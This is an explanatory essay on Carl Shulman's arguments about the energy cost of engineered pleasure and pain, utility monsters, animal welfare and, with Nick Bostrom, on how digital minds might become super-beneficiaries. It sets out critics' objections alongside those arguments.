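# Carl Shulman on engineered pleasure and pain, super-beneficiaries and the division of the future

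## Background: welfare per unit of resources and Shulman's part in the debate

Carl Shulman is a researcher who has written since 2012 about how much well-being a fixed amount of energy, money or computing hardware could produce if people could design the minds that experience it. Humans are probably inefficient at turning resources into well-being. A person needs food, warmth, medicine and company just to get by, and a second house adds little happiness beyond the first. A digital mind, meaning a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have experiences, preferences or moral status, need not have these limits. If engineers could build one that got a thousand times as much well-being from each joule as a human does, who would have the better claim to that energy?

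### Shulman and the main texts

According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, Shulman began writing publicly in December 2006 on the blog Overcoming Bias. The economist Robin Hanson later invited him to become a regular author there. In 2010 Shulman wrote several papers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In early 2012 he was Director of Careers Research at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good.

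Shulman started his blog, *Reflective Disequilibrium*, in March 2012. On 24 March he posted *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a piece of about 630 words proposing that engineered pleasure and engineered pain would require the same amount of energy. The longest academic treatment followed in October 2020. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), by Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, described how digital minds might gain far more from resources than humans do. Both listed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford as their affiliation. They first posted the paper as "Sharing the World with Utility Monsters" and changed the title about a week later. They first drafted a companion text, "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society", in 2020, and it appeared on Bostrom's website in May or June 2022. Shulman has since returned to the subject in long interviews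 on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 and the 80,000 Hours podcast in June and July 2024.

### What well-being is, and how to add it up

Any figure for welfare per joule depends on what counts as welfare, and philosophers mostly choose among three accounts. Hedonists hold, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that pleasure is the only intrinsic good and pain the only intrinsic bad. On this view, a hot bath is good for the bather only because of how it feels. Preference theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. A mother who wants her son to thrive abroad is better off if he does, even while she has no news of him. Defenders of objective lists hold that certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, improve a life by a standard partly independent of the person's own feelings and beliefs. A man whose drinking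 companions privately despise him lacks friendship, however much he enjoys their company.

The choice between these theories matters more for digital minds than for people, because in people pleasure, satisfied wants and the listed goods tend to go together. Shulman and Bostrom point out that one can attribute preferences to a machine without any controversial assumption about consciousness, because doing so helps explain its behavior. Attributing pleasure to a machine does require such an assumption, so a preference theorist may have to take a digital mind's interests seriously while a hedonist still doubts that it has any.

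Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, regardless of who has it. On this view, a town that can afford only one building should choose a swimming pool over an opera house if swimmers would gain more in total than operagoers. A total utilitarian who is also a hedonist ranks outcomes by P − S, where P is total pleasure and S is total suffering.

Negative-leaning utilitarians hold that a unit of suffering counts for more than a unit of happiness, so they rank outcomes by P − wS, with w greater than 1. Suppose someone can spare a neighbour an evening of toothache by missing a concert that would give as much pleasure as the toothache gives pain. A total utilitarian is indifferent between the two options, but with w at 3, it would take three such concerts to balance the toothache. Knutsson (2017), a critic of Shulman's 2012 post, observes that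 this way of distinguishing the two views assumes that amounts of pleasure and pain can be measured against each other, and he doubts that anyone has shown that they can. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, describes how someone could reach the negative-leaning view by starting from preferences. A creature in agony can want relief so badly that its wish seems infinitely strong, and someone who counts wishes then has to give suffering a very large weight.

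Both kinds of utilitarian count everyone who might come to exist. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so creating a happy person is not in itself a benefit. On this view, a couple thinking about a second child should consider how a sibling would affect their daughter, but the happiness the second child would enjoy is no reason to have the child.

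In November 2019 Shulman argued on Reflective Disequilibrium that this view may not dismiss the claims of minds nobody has yet built as easily as it seems to. He considered the symmetric version, which counts only "necessary" people, those who will exist whatever one chooses, and disregards everyone else, whether their lives are happy or wretched. Almost any act on Earth soon alters which children people conceive, so nearly everyone in the far future is contingent, and the philosopher Michael Plant had concluded that altruists should focus on short-run effects on long-lived creatures that already exist. Shulman answered that necessary people might be astronomically numerous. Technology might greatly extend the lives of people now alive, distant aliens may exist regardless of what humans do, and one existing person might divide into many. For anyone who gives these possibilities some credence,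 he argued, they account for most of the expected effect on necessary people. The reply disputes Plant's factual assumptions and not the moral principle, so its strength depends on one's credence in life extension, aliens or fission.

### Utility monsters and large populations

In 1974 Robert Nozick posed a problem for utilitarians that applies closely to designed minds. He imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If ten people have a loaf each and would get five units of well-being from eating it, while the monster would get a hundred from each loaf, total well-being is 50 if the people eat and 1,000 if the monster does. Utilitarians therefore seem bound to give the monster everything, and eventually to sacrifice everyone to it. Nozick thought this unacceptable and counted it against the theory.

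A very large population raises Nozick's problem without any strange individual in it. This answers the possible objection that a creature like Nozick's doesn't exist and that nobody can really picture one. Derek Parfit granted in 1984 that a single life with millions of times the value of the best human life is hard to conceive. Large numbers of people are not hard to conceive, however, and a million good lives add up to as much value as that one life.

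The crowd is in one respect the harder case, because adding people does not bring diminishing returns. A single person usually gains less from each further loaf, so a utilitarian dividing bread among a fixed group gives everyone some, until another slice would do each of them equal good. But if each new loaf feeds a new person, the millionth person gains as much as the first. Suppose one kind of mind yields *a* units of well-being per joule and another yields *b*, and engineers can make as many of either as the energy allows. Total well-being is then *a* times the energy given to the first kind plus *b* times the energy given to the second. This total is largest when the more efficient kind gets all the energy, even if it is only one per cent more efficient.

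Nozick's objection was aimed at utilitarians, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that the same problem arises to some degree for most reasonable moral views. Even if nobody violates anyone's rights, a being that would gain much more from state aid or scarce natural resources may have a stronger claim to them, and the share that humans could justifiably claim would then be smaller.

### The same question about animals

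Shulman has written several blog posts about creatures that already exist in enormous numbers, each with an unknown amount of well-being. In 2013, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, he estimated how total brain mass was divided among humans and farmed land animals. There were 20.7 billion chickens and 7.1 billion people, but a chicken's brain weighs about 4 grams and a human's about 1,350. Humans therefore had about 90 per cent of the combined mass, cows 6 per cent and chickens less than 1 per cent. He later added neuron counts from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, by which the world's chickens and cows each had less than 1 per cent of the human total.

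Shulman did not assert that feeling is proportional to brain mass. When a reader asked what the post was for, he called it a reference for people already interested in the question. Another commenter suggested that a small brain may devote a larger share of its mass to emotion and less to overhead, so a gram of it could produce more feeling than a gram of human brain. The same commenter also thought humans were more likely to be conscious at all, which counts in favor of human brains.

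In a 2015 post on Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman cited a survey by Pablo Stafforini and Aron Vallinder in which 7 of 13 experts put the probability that insects can suffer at between 20 and 50 per cent. There are probably hundreds of thousands of ants and termites for every farmed land animal. Shulman found that agriculture's effects on wild animals mattered more than its effects on farmed animals under every brain-weighting formula he considered. Insects are a real example of the large population Parfit imagined. But the argument rests on a survey of 13 people, which Shulman wanted to be much bigger, and on a probability that nobody knows how to check.

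Shulman also argued, in the Reflective Disequilibrium post *Breeding happier animals* (December 2012), that ordinary selective breeding could reduce animals' pain and fear without any futuristic technology, as it had already changed other traits. In one experiment, researchers gave the same old-fashioned feed to modern turkeys and a 1966 strain; the modern birds reached 39 pounds and the older strain 21. Dairy breeders already rank bulls by "lifetime net merit", an index that combines many traits into a dollar value, and Shulman proposed adding welfare measures such as fear responses and levels of the stress hormone cortisol. A commenter objected that success in breeding for size does not show that one can breed for less pain. The objection is fair, since Shulman argued from the general power of breeding over heritable traits and acknowledged that no one had yet applied it to the capacity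 for pain or pleasure. He compared the proposal to cage-free campaigns, and a later note at the top of the post states that reducing misery in this way would not justify factory farming.

### Hedonium, dolorium and utilitronium

Breeders have to start from a turkey or a cow. In his March 2012 post, Shulman had dropped that restriction and imagined hardware built only to produce feelings. *Hedonium* is matter or computing hardware organised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and *dolorium* is the equivalent for pain. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reproduced on the quotation page *Hedonium*, Bostrom suggests what hedonium might be like. An AI whose only goal was pleasure would run digital minds in states of euphoria and, to save resources, leave out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require. It might simulate only the reward circuitry.

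According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, Shulman introduced the word in that post. That appears to be right, but the idea is older than the word. LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, had a wiki page on "utilitronium" by June 2010. Contributors used the term for matter arranged to yield the most utility, however utility is defined. For a machine that values only paperclips, that would be paperclips. For a classical utilitarian, they suggested, it would most likely be computers simulating minds in the highest possible pleasure. By January 2011 they were also discussing "orgasmium", a uniform substance in constant bliss, and they added "hedonium" to the page only in a later revision. Someone may have used "hedonium" in a comment thread before Shulman's post, but the wikis record no example.

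Few people want to become any of these substances. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, attributes this partly to the loss of the self. If someone's matter turned into undifferentiated bliss, the bliss would not seem to be *theirs*. Raising a person's ordinary level of happiness, even greatly, would seem to preserve most of their memories and values.

Shulman connected hedonium with Nozick's utility monster in May 2012, about six weeks after the first post. He wrote on Reflective Disequilibrium that humans probably do not generate pleasure as efficiently as possible, so hedonium may serve as a "surrogate utility monster". On a utilitarian calculation, converting the entire galaxy to hedonium, including human bodies, would be better than leaving humans a portion to enjoy for a few hundred billion years.

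He contrasted this with a contractualist view, on which moral duties resemble the terms of an insurance policy. Householders buy fire insurance before they know whose house will burn because each expects to benefit, and a duty to rescue strangers may have a similar basis. A bare program with no senses, memory or personality cannot take part in such a bargain, and people who know that they are people have little reason to insure themselves against being hedonium. They could even accept a future that a utilitarian would call a disaster, in which competition wasted most of the resources, provided that humans now alive received a small share, enough for lives of a billion years.

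What the bargainers would agree to depends on how little they know. John Rawls imagined people who agree on principles of justice without knowing who in society they will be. Shulman noted that they could also be denied the knowledge that they will exist. A world of a trillion people would then offer them a thousand times as many chances of existing as a world of a billion, so they would care a great deal about filling the universe, much as total utilitarians do. Shulman did not say how much the bargainers should know. He added that he remained "personally sympathetic to the utilitarian take in many domains", including the cases he had just discussed.

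## 2012: the argument that engineered pleasure and pain cost the same

### From cheap emulation to H = D

Shulman began the post of 24 March 2012 by considering computing hardware that could emulate an animal's nervous system, reproducing its workings in software, with much less energy than the animal needs. If a computer could run a mouse's brain on a hundredth of the energy, each joule would produce a hundred times as much of whatever the mouse feels. Engineers could also build hedonium or dolorium instead of emulating a mouse.

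Shulman then defined two rates. H is the number of hedons, or units of pleasure, that hedonium produces per joule or per computation. D is the number of dolors, or units of pain, that dolorium produces per joule or per computation. "By symmetry," he wrote, "my default expectation would be that H=D."

Shulman knew that measuring pleasure and pain involves definitions and moral judgments, and that some people build a moral weight into the unit itself. But in the passage that Knutsson quotes, he thought the symmetry still seemed to hold if one went by how agents judge and act when choosing between options, and by how many neurons, or their equivalents, are involved.

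The word "default" hides a gap in the argument. If nobody has any reason to think that either pleasure or pain takes fewer resources to produce, it is fair to treat the two possibilities as equally likely, but not to conclude that both take about the same amount. Someone who knows nothing about Chad or Niger has no idea which has more goats, but would be unwise to conclude that they have the same number. Shulman's argument needs pleasure and pain to be similar kinds of process, so that a large difference in the resources they take would be surprising. One reader defended the post by appealing to Occam's razor, arguing that an asymmetry that persisted at the limits of technology would be an odd extra fact about the world.

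### Why human pain may be stronger than human pleasure

The obvious evidence against H = D is that human pain seems to be able to get more intense than human pleasure. Few people would agree to burn for a minute in return for a minute of the best pleasure they have ever had.

Shulman answered that evolution would produce this gap even if pleasure and pain took equal resources to create. An animal caught in a fire can lose, within seconds, all the offspring it would otherwise have had, but it can't gain anything comparable that quickly. A meal keeps it alive a little longer, and a mating adds at most one litter. If the animal could otherwise expect ten more litters, it loses ten in the fire and gains one from the mating, so a brain whose feelings were proportional to the stakes would make the fire ten times as painful as the mating was pleasant. Shulman made this point in 2012 by comparing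 orgasm with deadly injury, and he and Bostrom made it again in 2020 using fire, meals and mating.

An engineer has no such reason to limit pleasure. Hedonium does not reproduce, so the intensity of its pleasure need not match the reproductive value of a mating. Shulman saw "nothing problematic about the idea of much more intense pleasures", intense enough that experiencing them along with great pains would be satisfying on balance.

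The evolutionary premise is fairly secure. Magnus Vinding, who rejects most of what people build on it, examined it in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022). (Suffering-focused views give special priority to reducing suffering.) He accepted that avoiding the worst outcome probably mattered more, moment to moment, than attaining the best one. He had considered whether a big win might affect an animal's reproductive success as much as death does, since a powerful man can father a great many children. But such a man has to father them one at a time, while a single death rules out all the later ones.

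Evolution may also explain why it is currently easier to cause intense pain than intense pleasure. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *S-risks* (possible events involving astronomical amounts of suffering) pointed out that animals look for ways to get pleasure without doing what it evolved to reward. Natural selection has had to block these shortcuts. Food is less pleasant on a full stomach, boredom limits play, and populations with access to alcohol evolve resistance to it. Animals don't look for ways to maximise their own pain, so there was less selection pressure to make pain hard to trigger. On this account, someone with fine control over a nervous system could remove the blocks and make pleasure as easy to produce as pain.

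It is harder to explain why animals have both feelings at all. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* offers several speculative answers, though its author remains very confused. One possible answer is that having both saves energy. Suppose an animal finds 10, 12 and 15 berries on three days. If its brain produces one unit of pleasure per berry, it produces 37 units of feeling in total. If it instead treats 12 berries as neutral, it produces two units of pain on the worst day, nothing on the middle day and three units of pleasure on the best. That totals five units, and the differences between the days are the same. An animal with little energy to spare might therefore evolve to suffer on bad days even though pleasure alone could have guided it. Hedonium doesn't have to forage, so this reason for including pain would not apply to it.

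It could apply to designed minds that have to work for a living. Vinding argues that in a highly competitive future, intense suffering might remain useful as a motive, as it seems to have been for animals. If so, there could be far more pain than pleasure. But this would be because the pain was useful, and H could still equal D.

### How the tradeoff mixes two disagreements

Shulman proposed distinguishing ordinary hedonistic utilitarians from "negative-biased" ones by how much hedonium they would want in exchange for dolorium. One joule of dolorium produces D units of pain. With w as the moral weight of pain, it takes wD units of pleasure to make up for them. One joule of hedonium produces H units of pleasure, so the price of a joule of dolorium is

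w × D/H joules of hedonium.

Suppose Ann and Ben both demand 10 joules spent on pleasure to make up for each joule spent on pain. Ann thinks a joule can produce as much pleasure as pain but that pain matters ten times as much, so for her w = 10 and H = D. Ben gives them equal weight but thinks a joule can produce ten times as much pain as pleasure, so for him w = 1 and D = 10H. If an engineer proved that H = D, Ben would demand only one joule and Ann would still demand 10. Only Ann is a negative-leaning utilitarian, but we couldn't tell that from their original demands.

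Knutsson objects that the test combines a moral disagreement with an empirical one, whereas w alone already separates the two kinds of utilitarian. If the aim is only to sort people by outlook, he generally prefers familiar cases, such as choosing between preventing one person's day of torture and adding some number of pleasant days to other people's lives. Shulman's test does work if H = D, because its result is then w, but it can't help anyone who still doubts that H = D.

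### What counts as a unit

Knutsson's main objection is that nobody has said what a hedon or a dolor is. He compares Shulman's question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One could call the units "fearons" and "pridons", but until someone explained how much fear makes a fearon, nobody could say which took more joules. He also doubts that pleasure and pain are comparable quantities, so better instruments might not help.

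One of the main proposals in the philosophical literature is to measure pleasure and pain in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a subject can detect. Researchers could perhaps ask people to report such differences in moderate pains. It is much less clear how the method would work for a fish, let alone for hardware optimised to produce these differences. Knutsson suspects that a machine could produce an enormous number of them without suffering very badly.

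People who reject symmetry can have this problem too. As the *Suffering-focused ethics (SFE) FAQ* acknowledges, someone who says that pain matters ten times as much as the same amount of pleasure needs to know what "the same amount" means. Without a measure free of value judgments, both positions are equally incoherent. Only people who refuse to trade happiness against suffering at all don't need such a measure.

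The choice of unit can settle the dispute by definition. A reader of Shulman's post suggested that a pain and a pleasure are equal when one is morally indifferent between them. Such units could be used directly in decisions, but they make w equal to 1 by definition. Ann could then no longer state her view and would have to say, with Ben, that dolorium is ten times as efficient. A critic of the suggestion asked how one could then define the suffering-focused views. That critic was willing to use energy as a rough stand-in for intensity. But if a unit is defined as whatever optimised hardware produces from a joule, H equals D by definition and Ben can't state his view. H = D can be a discovery only if the unit is defined some other way.

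Shulman's mention of choices suggests one source. A pleasure and a pain could be called equal when someone who knows both well would be only just willing to accept the pain to get the pleasure. People often make such trades, as when they take painful jobs for money or go through childbirth to have a child, and mice will cross electrified surfaces to reach tastier food. These choices may help to define a unit, but it is harder to see how they could be evidence that H = D, and Knutsson asks Shulman to explain this. The existing data come from humans and other animals, and Shulman himself argues that evolution has skewed their pains and pleasures.

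Neuron counts raise a similar difficulty. Engineers could compare the number of neurons needed for a unit of pleasure with the number needed for a unit of pain only if someone first told them which pleasure and which pain to compare. If they instead assumed that equal numbers of neurons produce equal amounts of feeling, they would be assuming most of the conclusion.

One could also consult the choices of minds that don't exist yet. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant granted that engineers could build agents for whom pleasure and pain take equal resources, but doubted that humans would sympathise with such agents enough to give them the universe. Engineered minds pose a serious problem for the choice test, because a designer who can set how strongly a mind feels can presumably also set what it will accept. The mind's willingness to trade pain for pleasure might then reflect only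 the designer's settings.

The reply was to imagine a person born deaf who gains hearing. An engineer could make some sounds painful to this person and others delightful, and set the intensity of each. The commenter thought that the new pains and pleasures would count equally, and that anyone who dismissed the pleasures as artificial should dismiss the pains as well. Similarly, people with pain asymbolia recognise pain but do not suffer from it, yet they should still object to the torture of others. Never having felt something is therefore no reason to ignore it, and this also applies to pleasures that no human has felt. That is a good reason to take engineered pleasures seriously, but it does not establish how many of them would equal a given pain.

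Ole Martin Moen offers a theory on which the comparison makes sense. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, he argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. If he is right, Knutsson's fear and pride are a poor analogy, because they are not opposites of this kind. But one can accept Moen's theory and still think that D is larger than H, because a single scale need not extend equally far in both directions, and equal changes along it need not take equal energy. Temperature, for example, stops at absolute zero on one side and runs up to the temperatures of stars on the other, and cooling a room by ten degrees can take a different amount of energy than heating it by ten.

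### Intensity, design and goods other than pleasure

Knutsson points out that Shulman defines dolorium by the largest total pain per joule, so it need not be the worst agony possible. A thousand units of pain might go to one mind in torment or to a thousand minds with one unit each. If the mild version takes slightly less energy, optimised hardware will produce a lot of mild discomfort. H could therefore equal D even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure.

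A total utilitarian cares only about the sum, but others care a great deal about how the pain is distributed. *Is my suffering focus a bias?*, on the Reducing Suffering site, suggests that about 100 people's mild pleasure might outweigh one person's mild pain. For burning alive, it leaves open whether outweighing one minute would take billions of years of happiness (a billion years is about 500 trillion minutes) or whether no amount would be enough. Someone with these views has no single value of w to put into the formula, and would need to know whether the dolorium felt like a headache or like burning alive before choosing one.

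Shulman's rates also cover only running the hardware, not creating it. Knutsson notes that the hardware and software for pain may be cheaper or easier to create, even if pain and pleasure use the same energy once the systems exist. This matters less the more one produces. If engineers develop a design once and copy it across a galaxy, the design work per copy is close to zero. It would matter a lot if they found the design for pain first, or never found one for pleasure. Knutsson also asks whether "optimised" means the best that physics allows or the best that anyone is likely to build. Shulman's symmetry is most plausible at the limit of physics, which may be far from anything people actually make.

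Many people also want more from the future than pleasure. A commenter on *S-risks* argued that what humans value seems harder to produce in large amounts than what they want to avoid, because pain alone is enough to make a future terrible. A good future might need friendship, knowledge and real achievements, which take more than a blissful program. A defender of symmetry can ask why pleasure should be a mere sign of the things people value when pain is bad in itself. If pain is only a signal of damage, then dolorium is as empty as hedonium. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the two feelings differently without giving a reason. But an objective-list view could provide a reason, since it can count both pleasure and the absence of pain as goods, and friendship as a further good that hedonium lacks.

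### Whether equal amounts matter equally

Even if someone solved the problem of units and proved that H = D, Vinding would not accept that a unit of pleasure can make up for a unit of pain. If it could, torturing some beings for the pleasure of others would in theory be right, provided the pleasure was large enough. Defenders of symmetry often reply that nobody should do this in practice, or that the case is unrealistic. Vinding answers that the theory still implies it, and that people face a realistic version whenever they must choose between preventing extreme suffering and creating new happy beings. He also argues that suffering is urgent in a way that missing happiness is not, because if nobody creates a blissful mind, no one goes without the bliss.

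This objection applies to people who use the 2012 post to argue that w = 1. Shulman's equation is about production, and a negative-leaning utilitarian can accept it while still demanding 10 joules. His evolutionary explanation does give such a person some reason for self-doubt, since brains that evolved to dread injury might exaggerate how much suffering matters. One reader with suffering-focused views agreed, but replied that the asymmetry remained even when the pain was mild and the pleasure great. To this reader, giving someone a day-long headache seemed far worse than removing all experience from someone's wedding day for a time. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Vinding quotes, reports the same intuition about cases where the happiness is clearly more intense than the suffering.

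Such cases answer the charge that suffering-focused people have simply compared torture with chocolate. They do not rule out a subtler bias, because evolution could have affected how much people mind pain as well as how intensely they feel it. Vinding also cites a possible bias in the other direction. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that humans have an "existence bias" and will do almost anything to go on living, which may make them too ready to believe that happiness outweighs suffering. A commenter on *S-risks* drew the opposite lesson. Suffering-focused utilitarians tend to explain away animals' wish to stay alive as a product of evolution, but the commenter saw no reason to trust the horror of intense pain more than that wish, since both have the same origin. If both intuitions are suspect, the evolutionary argument leaves us about as uncertain as before.

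Vinding is also sympathetic to a more radical position, that pleasure has no positive side at all. Some Epicureans held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, so nothing is better than being wholly undisturbed. On this view, eating when hungry is good because it removes the hunger. Hedonium could then be undisturbed at best. It would produce no units above zero, so H would be zero and no amount of hedonium could outweigh a joule of dolorium. In support, Vinding mentions the meditator Roger Thisdell, who has experienced many unusually blissful states but still denies that pleasure has a positive side. The mouse on the electrified floor seems to be evidence against this view, since it accepts pain to get a treat. But an Epicurean can reply that the mouse is escaping a craving, which would produce the same behaviour.

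Vinding also asks what Shulman meant by pleasures and pains that are together "satisfying on balance". Someone who has both in one life can look back and judge that it was worth it. If the pain is in one mind and the pleasure in another, the mind in pain gets nothing in return and might declare that nothing could compensate for its experience. A total utilitarian will say that its suffering is already included in the sum. Vinding thinks that weighing it like this overrules the being with the most at stake. Vinding and the total utilitarian would disagree in the same way if the two minds were human, so measuring H and D could not settle their disagreement.

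### Choosing without knowing the ratio

People who care about the far future may have to act before anyone can measure H or D. One participant in the discussion of *S-risks* thought that a future full of suffering could be more than a million times worse than human extinction. Another replied that Shulman had given a reason why pleasure might be much more efficient in future minds than in current humans, and guessed that the chance of producing good things as efficiently as bad ones was better than 25 per cent. The second participant argued that even a chance of that size would quickly undermine the million-to-one ratio.

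Suppose a joule of dolorium produces a million units of pain, while a joule of hedonium has a 25 per cent chance of producing a million units of pleasure and otherwise produces one unit. The expected pleasure is about 250,000 units, so the pain is only four times as large. Extinction would prevent all that pleasure, so it would be a far greater loss than the first participant supposed.

But the result depends on holding the pain fixed. If a joule of hedonium always produces one unit of pleasure, and a joule of dolorium has a 25 per cent chance of producing one unit of pain and a 75 per cent chance of producing a million, the expected pain is about 750,000 times the expected pleasure, even though the possible ratios and their probabilities are the same as before. The commenter warned against averaging the ratio and recommended comparing the two expected values instead. That comparison requires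 a unit that stays the same size whichever possibility is true, and nobody in the dispute has yet supplied one.

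## 2020: how digital minds could gain more from resources than humans do

The 2012 post was about hardware that could only feel. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a chapter of *Rethinking Moral Status* (Oxford, 2021), Shulman and Bostrom considered machine minds that could also reason, want things and make their own decisions. They argued that these minds, too, could get far more well-being from resources than humans do.

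### Super-beneficiaries and super-patients

Shulman and Bostrom dropped Nozick's term "utility monster" because it is an insulting name for a being that has great needs or can live an extraordinarily good life. They replaced it with *super-beneficiary*, for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and *super-patient*, for a being with superhuman moral status.

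Suppose an hour of electricity can relieve either a human's pain or a digital mind's. If the digital mind's pain is ten times as bad, relieving it does ten times as much good, and the mind is a super-beneficiary. If the two pains are equally bad but the digital mind's matters ten times as much morally, the mind is a super-patient. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks super-patients are possible, because the mental capacities that give humans their moral status could exist to a higher degree. Others hold that humans already have "full" moral status, which nothing can exceed. Shulman and Bostrom mostly avoid this dispute and need only the weaker assumption that a digital mind's interests can count as much as a human's equally strong ones.

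Whether a mind is a super-beneficiary depends on its well-being divided by the resources it uses, so it could qualify by having very high well-being or by using very few resources. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways this could happen, some of which work only under particular theories of well-being.

### Numbers and cost

Software is easy to copy. As long as a digital mind earns more than its hardware costs, someone can buy more hardware and run another copy, so a population could grow as much within years as humans would in centuries. A mature copy of the newest edition can replace a deleted mind at once, whereas humans need nine months to produce "a drooling baby". Shulman and Bostrom worry that applying ordinary software practice to digital minds would lead to huge numbers of very short lives. A mind that could run for centuries but faces deletion after a week may have an especially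 strong claim to the resources that would keep it going.

Copying matters on any theory of well-being, but it does not by itself make anyone a super-beneficiary. David Mathers raised this objection in a 2022 EA Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*. If a million digital minds each live as well as a human and use as much energy, they have a thousand times the well-being of a thousand humans but use a thousand times the energy, so none of them gets more well-being from the same energy than a human does. Mathers allows that the passage on copying may just be in the wrong place, and his companion piece, *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, lists population growth separately.

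Shulman and Bostrom can accept the correction, since they distinguish in their abstract between the collective benefits of mass-produced minds and the benefits to exceptional individuals. Copying minds also keeps returns from diminishing, as in Parfit's large populations.

The second path is that digital minds could need fewer resources to live. A digital mind needs no food or medicine, doesn't age, and can live in a virtual house, which is cheaper than a real one. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life (10 × 12) for one month of human life. If the months are equally good, the digital minds get 120 times as much well-being from the same energy, and if a digital month is only a tenth as good, they still get 12 times as much. This path works on almost any theory, provided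 that digital minds have moral status.

Mathers objects that the paper gives little evidence for the low cost beyond the long decline in hardware prices. How efficient the digital minds in the example must be depends on what counts as sustaining a human. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts of food energy, so if only food counts, each digital mind would have to run on less than one watt, compared with about 20 for a human brain. If heating, transport and manufacturing bring the human's total to 6,000 watts, each digital mind could use 50. Neither figure is obviously physically impossible, but the lower one requires hardware much more efficient than the brain.

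### Speed

Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom believe digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans. They hold that we should measure well-being in subjective time, so a mind that experienced a thousand subjective years in one calendar year would get a thousand years' worth of benefit.

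Running a mind faster adds little to efficiency, however, because it takes more hardware. Suppose a mind at ordinary speed uses one unit of hardware and has one year of experience per calendar year. At double speed it has two years of experience but, on an estimate taken from Hanson, needs close to two units of hardware. If it needs 1.9 units, each unit produces about 5 per cent more experience than before, and if it needs 2.1, about 5 per cent less. Energy use should rise roughly in line with the hardware, so well-being per joule hardly changes. Well-being per joule falls near the limits of technology, where each further gain in speed takes more resources.

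Speed increases how much one individual can gain. A digital mind with a thousand times the usual hardware could have a thousand years of experience in a year, which a human could not do with a thousand times the usual income. This matters especially on person-affecting views, because the mind that benefits already exists.

Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), disputes the assumption that subjective time is the right measure. He asks what it means for time to feel longer, and doubts that either of the two most attractive answers would make a pain worse. One answer is that time seems to slow down when a person's thoughts speed up relative to the events around them. For example, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. But a pain does not seem worse merely because the sufferer is thinking faster.

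The other answer is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that a faster mind has more of them per second. Mogensen replies that eight hours of pain would be worse than one second even for a mind whose experience was continuous and had no frames to count. Frames might matter if people were briefly unconscious between them, because packing the frames more tightly would fill more of each second with pain. But the size of the gaps limits this effect. If each frame lasted 30 milliseconds and each gap 70, closing every gap would make the pain about 3.3 times as bad, not a million times.

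Many people are more impressed by a thought experiment in which engineers record all the activity in a woman's nervous system and replay her life on a computer, once over decades and once in under an hour. She has the same experiences each time and cannot tell the difference, so it seems the two lives must be equally good for her. Mogensen answers that a steady two-second pain can be indistinguishable from a one-second pain when their moments are matched up, even though the longer pain is worse.

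If happiness is measured by clock time, a happy mind slowed to a thousandth of its normal speed would need about a thousandth of the hardware and be happy for just as long. Unless slowing it down dulled the feeling, each joule would produce about a thousand times as much happiness. That is hard to believe, which counts against clock time as the measure. If it were true, slowed minds would be another kind of super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense. Mogensen presents his argument as a challenge to produce a better theory of felt duration, and grants that he cannot prove there isn't one.

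### Pleasure

Two paths depend on pleasure, so they count as gains for hedonists and for anyone else who considers pleasure a good. In the first, which Shulman and Bostrom call "hedonic skew", a mind could spend much more of its time in the pleasant states that humans already know. Its pleasure would not have to be limited by evolved traits such as boredom or by the scarcity of high status. Advanced technology could relax some of these limits for humans too, but it might require brain surgery or elaborate drugs, and a radical change might destroy the person it was meant to help. Designers of a new mind would not face that last risk, because there would be no earlier personality to preserve.

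The other path, "hedonic range", is more speculative. It relies on pleasures more intense than any human's, whose possibility Shulman had defended in 2012 on evolutionary grounds. Shulman and Bostrom argue that even when a feeling takes up all of a mind's attention, a larger mind, being "more conscious", could contain a greater amount of that feeling.

Mathers doubts that a mind could function if it never tired of its pleasures. Boredom makes people stop eating and do something else, and without it a mind might repeat one delightful experience forever. A hedonist could still call this mind a super-beneficiary, at least if someone else kept it running, but someone who thinks the best lives balance several goods could not.

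One can reply that Shulman and Bostrom write about loosening the limits on pleasure, not removing all variation in it. They also cite Pearce's proposal that minds could run on "gradients of bliss". A mind might get 100 units of pleasure from music, drop to 90 after an hour, and switch to mathematics at 95. It would have a reason to change activity without ever feeling bad. Whether such a contented mind would react quickly enough to danger remains an open engineering question.

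Mathers's other, more fundamental objection is that there is no settled way to compare the intensity of different minds' pleasures. He thinks one of the best proposals implies that the greatest possible pleasure is equally intense in every conscious mind. If so, no digital mind could be designed to feel more intense pleasure than humans can. A commenter suggested starting from a digital copy of a human brain, whose feelings should match the original's, and then making a series of changes that each plausibly strengthen those feelings. The final mind would have stronger feelings than the human, though there might be no fact about how much stronger.

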